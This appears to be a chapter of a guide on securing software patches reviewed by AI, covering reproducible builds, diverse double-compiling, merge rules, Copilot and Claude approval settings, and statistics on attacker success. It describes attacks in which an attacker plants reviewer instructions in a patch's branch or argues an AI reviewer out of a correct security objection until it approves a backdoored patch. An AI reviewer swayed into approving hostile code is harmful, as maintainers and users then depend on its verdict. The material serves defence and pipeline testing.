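Tests and reviews of source code also depend on the tools that compile the code into a program. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Two people can then build the program on separate machines and compare the files' hashes. If someone has tampered with one machine in a way that changes the program, the hashes will differ.

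Many builds aren't reproducible by default because the compiler or packaging tool records the time, the folder name or the order it found the files in. Developers have to remove those details or keep them constant before they can learn anything from a difference between two builds.

Both builders also have to start from the right source. Two builders using the compromised XZ Utils release package under the same conditions could have produced identical copies of the backdoor. Comparing either build with one made from the public repository, which lacked the line that activated the backdoor, would have revealed a difference.

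Independent builders will usually share a compiler as well. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a tampered compiler that adds a backdoor to a program it compiles. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it adds the tampering to the new compiler too. The source then looks harmless, and all builders who use that compiler will produce the same compromised program.

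Diverse double-compiling tests for this with a second compiler. The 2010 thesis on tampered compilers mentioned earlier describes the method in detail. Suppose A is the suspect compiler file, S is its published source, and A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with A itself. T is a different compiler that can also compile S.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B.
2. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
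3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will usually differ from A as a file, because T translates source code in its own way. But both are supposed to carry out the instructions in S, so they should behave identically as compilers and produce exactly the same output when they compile S. If A contains tampering that isn't in S, C won't have it and the comparison will fail.

The method requires a reproducible compilation and a compiler T that doesn't contain the same tampering. T can be slow or have unrelated bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a recorded date. A match is strong evidence because two compiler files with millions of bits won't match by accident, so an attacker would need to have tampered with both compilers in compatible ways. Agreement between two AI reviewers is weaker evidence because both can easily answer "approve" for the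 same bad reason.

A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. The `show(-1)` flaw is in the toy program's source, so every honest builder would reproduce it.

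## Deciding whether to merge and measuring how often the decision is wrong

Check results may conflict when a maintainer has to decide whether to merge a patch. Suppose somebody submits the toy patch that drops the lower limit from `show`. The patch builds, `show` still returns the three colours, and an AI reviewer approves the change, but the old PoC, `show(-1)`, returns the private label. The maintainer should reject the patch because one working exploit proves that the flaw is there, while approvals and passing tests only make a flaw less likely.

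For the same reason, a project shouldn't average its results or let the checks vote. It can decide in advance what each kind of finding requires:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| An exploit works on the patched program | Block |
| An expected test failed, crashed or never ran | Block until it runs and passes |
| The commit differs from the one that the checks ran on | Block and run the checks again |
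| A reviewer or tool raises a security objection that nobody has tested | Send to a specialist |
| The patch loosens a security check or undoes an old fix | Send to a specialist |
| The code contains an unexplained constant or data that nobody can read | Send to a specialist, or reject |
| The patch changes an old test's expected result | Ask a maintainer who knows the feature |
| A reviewer dislikes the style | Leave it to the author; don't block |

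A security objection should stay open until a test or a person resolves it. In Gong and colleagues' trial of defences, reviewers sometimes withdrew a correct objection, so a reviewer's later approval is a poor reason to drop that reviewer's earlier objection.

The specialist's main job is to state what the code must never do, which AI reviewers sometimes get wrong. When 1Password asked AI companies for feedback on its patching study, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running code rather than inspecting it, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers given what models can currently do.

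### How much scrutiny different code needs

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a release note of 17 November, describes a setting called Adaptive, in which Copilot assesses each pull request's complexity and risk and picks a review level, up to a maximum that administrators set. A documentation update may need only a "Lite" review, while a change to authentication logic benefits from "Max". Adaptive saves money on routine changes, but a patch's author writes most of what Copilot bases its assessment on, so an attacker may be able to make a risky change look routine.

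A project can instead set minimum requirements by file path, which the patch's wording can't change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a tool of this kind, now in public beta. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. For example, billing code might need approval from two people, while test fixtures (files that tests use) might need approval from one person after Claude's code review has passed. The tool reads the policy from the main branch and applies the strictest matching rule, so a patch can't relax its own requirements.

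A path is only a rough guide to risk, though. Most of the XZ Utils backdoor was in files that looked like test data, and a rule that treats every Markdown file as documentation would include files that instruct AI agents. A cautious policy might look like this:

| What the patch touches | Minimum approval |
|---|---|
| Help pages and translations, but not agent instruction files | An AI approval, with people checking a random sample |
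| Ordinary code with good tests | One maintainer other than the author |
| Logins, permissions, encryption or the handling of strangers' input | A specialist in that code as well |
| Build scripts, workflows, agent instructions or the approval policy | A maintainer responsible for releases |
| Compressed, compiled or generated files | A maintainer who can recreate them from readable source |

### When Copilot's approvals began to count

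GitHub's Copilot reviewer could only comment on pull requests until 1 September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview of approvals that count towards a repository's required number. If a repository requires one approval, Copilot's can now be enough. Before then, some projects, such as xbmc, had already let a general-purpose agent approve pull requests.

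The feature is off by default. Every Copilot review does include an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment doesn't count towards merging. These settings control the rest:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keeps approvals off everywhere or lets each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turns approvals on or off for all repositories, enables them for some, or leaves the choice to each repository |
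| Repository | Turns approvals on or off and limits them to chosen file paths |
| Review of new pushes | Makes Copilot review again automatically after each change |

If the author adds a commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Someone then has to request another review unless the project has turned on automatic reviews of new pushes.

Copilot's handling of instruction files matters more once its approvals count toward merging. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads custom instructions from the submitted branch so that developers can test changes to them before merging. An outsider may therefore be able to include instructions for the reviewer in a patch. In the GitInject experiments, this arrangement proved dangerous in workflows built on other companies' agents, but Copilot's reviewer wasn't tested. Repository administrators can stop reviews from using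 custom instructions, and should do so before turning approvals on if the project accepts patches from strangers.

Copilot also can't see replies to its comments. That closes one of the channels Gong and colleagues' attacker used, although the attacker can still write the code and the description.

Claude Approvals can let a patch merge unread in some less obvious ways. Anthropic warns that the author can count toward the required number of people, so a policy that requires one person may need nobody else. If the policy requires no people, a bot's patch can merge without any person having looked at it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because a rule allowing its approval doesn't start a code review. A project can avoid surprises by starting in observe mode, which reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it.

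### What to record about an AI approval

When an AI model approves a patch, the record should identify the exact commit, the model and its settings, the instructions it received, the files it read and the tests it ran. A record that says only "Approved by AI" doesn't give maintainers enough information to investigate a flaw found later. If a model turns out to miss a certain kind of flaw, maintainers can also use the full record to find the other patches it approved.

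According to GitHub's release note *Copilot code review* (6 November 2026), projects can use GitHub's API to identify Copilot's reviews and see the effort level, when that information is available, and the instructions and outside tools that Copilot reported as sources for a comment. The review overview also lists files that Copilot didn't review. If one of those files could affect security, the approval doesn't cover the whole patch.

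The same note gives two reasons to keep a copy of each review. Copilot can switch models when its preferred one is unavailable, so different models may have reviewed two patches approved on the same day. On later reviews of a pull request, GitHub also collapses and then hides findings unrelated to the latest changes, which could include an unanswered objection.

Reviews at the default "Balanced" level use three models, and another model combines their findings. A maintainer should still count the result as one approval, since models often make the same mistakes.

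### Measuring the pipeline with known flaws

A project can estimate how often it would approve a hostile patch by attacking a private copy of its own pipeline. Gong and colleagues' procedure adapts well to a single project:

1. Choose past vulnerabilities that have a fix and a PoC. Confirm that the PoC works before the fix and fails after it.
2. Reintroduce each flaw in the private copy and submit it from an account with an outsider's permissions. Remove the original fix from the history so that the reviewer can't look it up.
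3. Let a tester revise the patch in response to objections, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. After an approval, fetch the approved commit and run the exploit. Count the attack as successful only if the exploit still works.
5. Submit genuine fixes and ordinary contributions through the same pipeline, and count how many it rejects.

The last step prevents a misleading result, because a pipeline that rejects every patch would stop every attack. By the rule of three, a project would need to accept about 300 different honest patches without a rejection to conclude that its false-rejection rate is below 1%.

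Published rates are a poor substitute for this test. Of the 159 vulnerabilities in Gong and colleagues' benchmark, 72 were in Node.js packages and only nine were in C programs, so the maintainer of a C library can learn little from the average. The main attack cost $421 in model use, or about $2.65 per vulnerability, so testing 30 old flaws would cost about $80. Setting up the programs and exploits would take additional time.

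#### How precise the result is

Gong and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 33 of 159 vulnerabilities, or 20.8%. Another sample of vulnerabilities would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of such samples. The researchers use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

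(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 33 of 159, this becomes (0.2196 ± 0.0642) / 1.0242, which gives an interval of 15.2% to 27.7%. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of cases, but only the 159-case row is a real result.

| Flaws tested | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| 30 | 6 | 20.0% | 9.5–37.3% |
| 159 | 33 | 20.8% | 15.2–27.7% |
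| 600 | 125 | 20.8% | 17.8–24.3% |

A project that stops all 20 of its test attacks can't rule out that 16% of such attacks would succeed. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which test cases were chosen. If real attackers are more skilled than the tester, or use a kind of flaw that the project never tested, the true rate could be well outside that interval.

### Why few approved patches are malicious but a persistent attacker often succeeds

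Suppose a project receives 5,000 patches, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. It approves 95% of the honest patches, and each malicious patch has a 20.8% chance of being approved with its flaw intact.

| | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4,995 | 4,745 |
| Malicious | 5 | 1.04 on average |

About one approved patch in 4,600 is malicious (4,746 / 1.04). The general calculation is:

P(malicious if approved) = (0.001 × 0.208) / (0.001 × 0.208 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 1/4,600

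If one attacker sent all five malicious patches, the project would have a (1 − 0.208)⁵, or about 31%, chance of rejecting them all, so the attacker would get at least one through about 69% of the time.

Both results describe the same 5,000 patches. Any given approved patch is unlikely to be malicious because honest contributors send far more patches than the attacker does. But the attacker needs only one approval, and the project is more likely than not to have merged at least one malicious patch.

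In this calculation, the AI approval reduces the odds that a patch is malicious by a factor of about 4.6 (0.95 / 0.208), from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,600. The approval is useful evidence, but the final odds are low mainly because the calculation assumes that malicious patches are rare to begin with.

These results rest on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Basis | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 submission in 1,000 is malicious | Invented for the example | At 1 in 10,000, about 1 approved patch in 46,000 is malicious |
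| 95% of honest patches pass | Invented for the example | At 50%, about 1 approved patch in 2,400 is malicious |
| 20.8% of attacks succeed | Measured against one reviewer, with an attacker who could change only code | At the 44.0% measured when the attacker could also edit the text and reply, the results are about 1 in 2,200 and 95% |
| The five attempts are independent | Assumed | If they share the same weakness, the chance of at least one success can be as low as 20.8% |

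An attempt here means a separate pull request. The 20.8% figure already includes up to five rounds of review per pull request, so five rounds on a single pull request don't raise it to 69%.

The five attempts are most plausibly independent when the attacker tries five unrelated flaws. In two of Gong and colleagues' runs on the same 159 vulnerabilities, the attacker succeeded on 33 and 70, and 20 of these were the same. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 15, so some vulnerabilities were probably easier to get approved than others. An attacker who retries a difficult one may therefore succeed less often than the 69% calculated by assuming independence, while one who can recognise the easy ones may succeed more often. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since an interval of 15.2% to 27.7% for one attempt becomes 56% to 80% for at least one success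 in five.

Finally, the 1 in 4,600 counts only malicious patches. Honest patches can contain exploitable mistakes as well, and these may be much more common.

### What closer review costs

Across the 33 cases in Gong and colleagues' defence trial, default review cost $12, or about $0.36 per case, and root-cause review cost $52, or about $1.58 per case. These costs cover up to five rounds of review. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, a 20-minute review by a specialist would cost about $33, and $1.58 would pay for less than a minute of their time.

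Root-cause review adds about $1.21 per patch, which is small compared with the cost of human review. For 1,000 honest patches, that comes to about $1,200 in model costs, the price of 36 specialist reviews. If the stricter reviewer wrongly sent more than 36 extra patches to a specialist, the false alarms would cost more than the added model use. Gong and colleagues' 33 genuine fixes are too few to tell whether false alarms would be that frequent.

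The researchers suggest starting with the default review and switching to a security-focused review when a security risk appears. This saves money, but the default reviewer may miss the risk. A project can avoid relying on the default reviewer to detect risks by using file paths to decide which changes get the security-focused review.

Writing a patch also costs little compared with checking it. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 or $2.81 per attempt, depending on the model, to generate and validate a patch. Those figures exclude the cost of confirming that the patch fully closes the vulnerability and preserves the program's intended behaviour.

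### Limiting how often an attacker can try

A limit on review rounds helps only if it is strict. In the code-only attack, 6.3% of attempts had succeeded after the first round, 16.4% after the third, and 20.8% by the end. Stopping after three rounds would have prevented only seven of the 33 successes. When the attacker could also edit the text and reply, 62 of its 70 successes came in the first three rounds.

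Having a person take over after the AI reviewer's first security objection would be more effective. If each pull request got only one AI verdict, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be about 28% instead of 69%. Honest contributors would wait longer, but only for patches that had raised a security concern.

The limit must still apply when someone opens a new pull request or uses a new account. Maintainers can list rejected changes by the code they affect, so that a similar patch goes to the person who handled the earlier one. GitHub also lets administrators control whether people with external Copilot licences can request reviews, according to its release note *Copilot code review* (8 October 2026). This limits how much an attacker can practise on the project's own reviewer, though they can still practise on a private copy.

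### Releasing a patch gradually

After merging a patch, a project can use a staged release, which gives the new version to a small group of users or machines first. The project compares their errors, crashes, speed and network traffic with those of the old version, and extends the release if nothing looks wrong. If something does, it returns those machines to the old version, which is called a rollback.

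This works well for ordinary faults but protects much less against a conditional payload, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete to trigger it. Monitoring may still reveal a side effect, such as the half-second login delay that exposed the XZ backdoor.

Rolling back a patch removes its code but doesn't undo any damage the code has already done. If malicious code in the patch might have copied passwords or keys, the project has to replace them. Rolling back a security fix also restores the original vulnerability, so the team should have another way to protect users, such as turning off the affected feature.

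The outages of November 2026 show why gradual release matters even without an attacker. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov, a security company's technology chief, as saying that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also links some of the failures to patches for flaws that AI had found. The causes of individual outages were still unclear at the time, so these accounts are better evidence of pressure to patch quickly than of how many outages that pressure caused.

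### When waiting is the greater risk

Slow checks can also harm users, who stay exposed to a known flaw while a good fix waits for approval. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing as known to be exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Of the vulnerabilities on its list in that half-year, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. In those cases, even a one-day check leaves users exposed to attacks that have already begun.

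Most vulnerabilities are less urgent. The Straits Times reports that about 100,000 had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, and that 1,363 of them were known to have been exploited. That is about 1.4%, although some exploitation goes unnoticed.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies in June to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. It assesses risk by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. CyberScoop reports that if all four factors indicate high risk, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether somebody has already broken in. The deadlines apply to agencies that install patches, but if the software's maintainers are slow to decide whether to merge a patch, everyone who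 depends on it has to wait.

A maintainer can weigh the risk of releasing a bad patch against the risk of an attack while users wait for it. Suppose one more day of checking would lower the chance of releasing a patch that leaves users exposed from 20% to 8%, and that a bad patch and an attack during the delay would do equal damage. The extra day is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day is below 12%. At 1%, the maintainer should finish the checks before releasing the patch, but at 30% they should release it and continue checking afterwards. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be rough estimates, but one deadline doesn't suit every patch because the risks vary.

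Much of the delay may come from waiting for a person rather than from running tests. In an emergency, a project can move the patch to the front of the queue, run the build, the PoC and the main branch's tests at once, and begin a staged release while a specialist reads the code. It shouldn't save time by running the patch on a machine that holds secrets or by skipping the PoC.

An attacker can also invent an emergency. Maintainers should use the fast procedure only for a flaw that they have reproduced themselves or that a trusted source lists as exploited, regardless of any urgency claimed in the patch's description.
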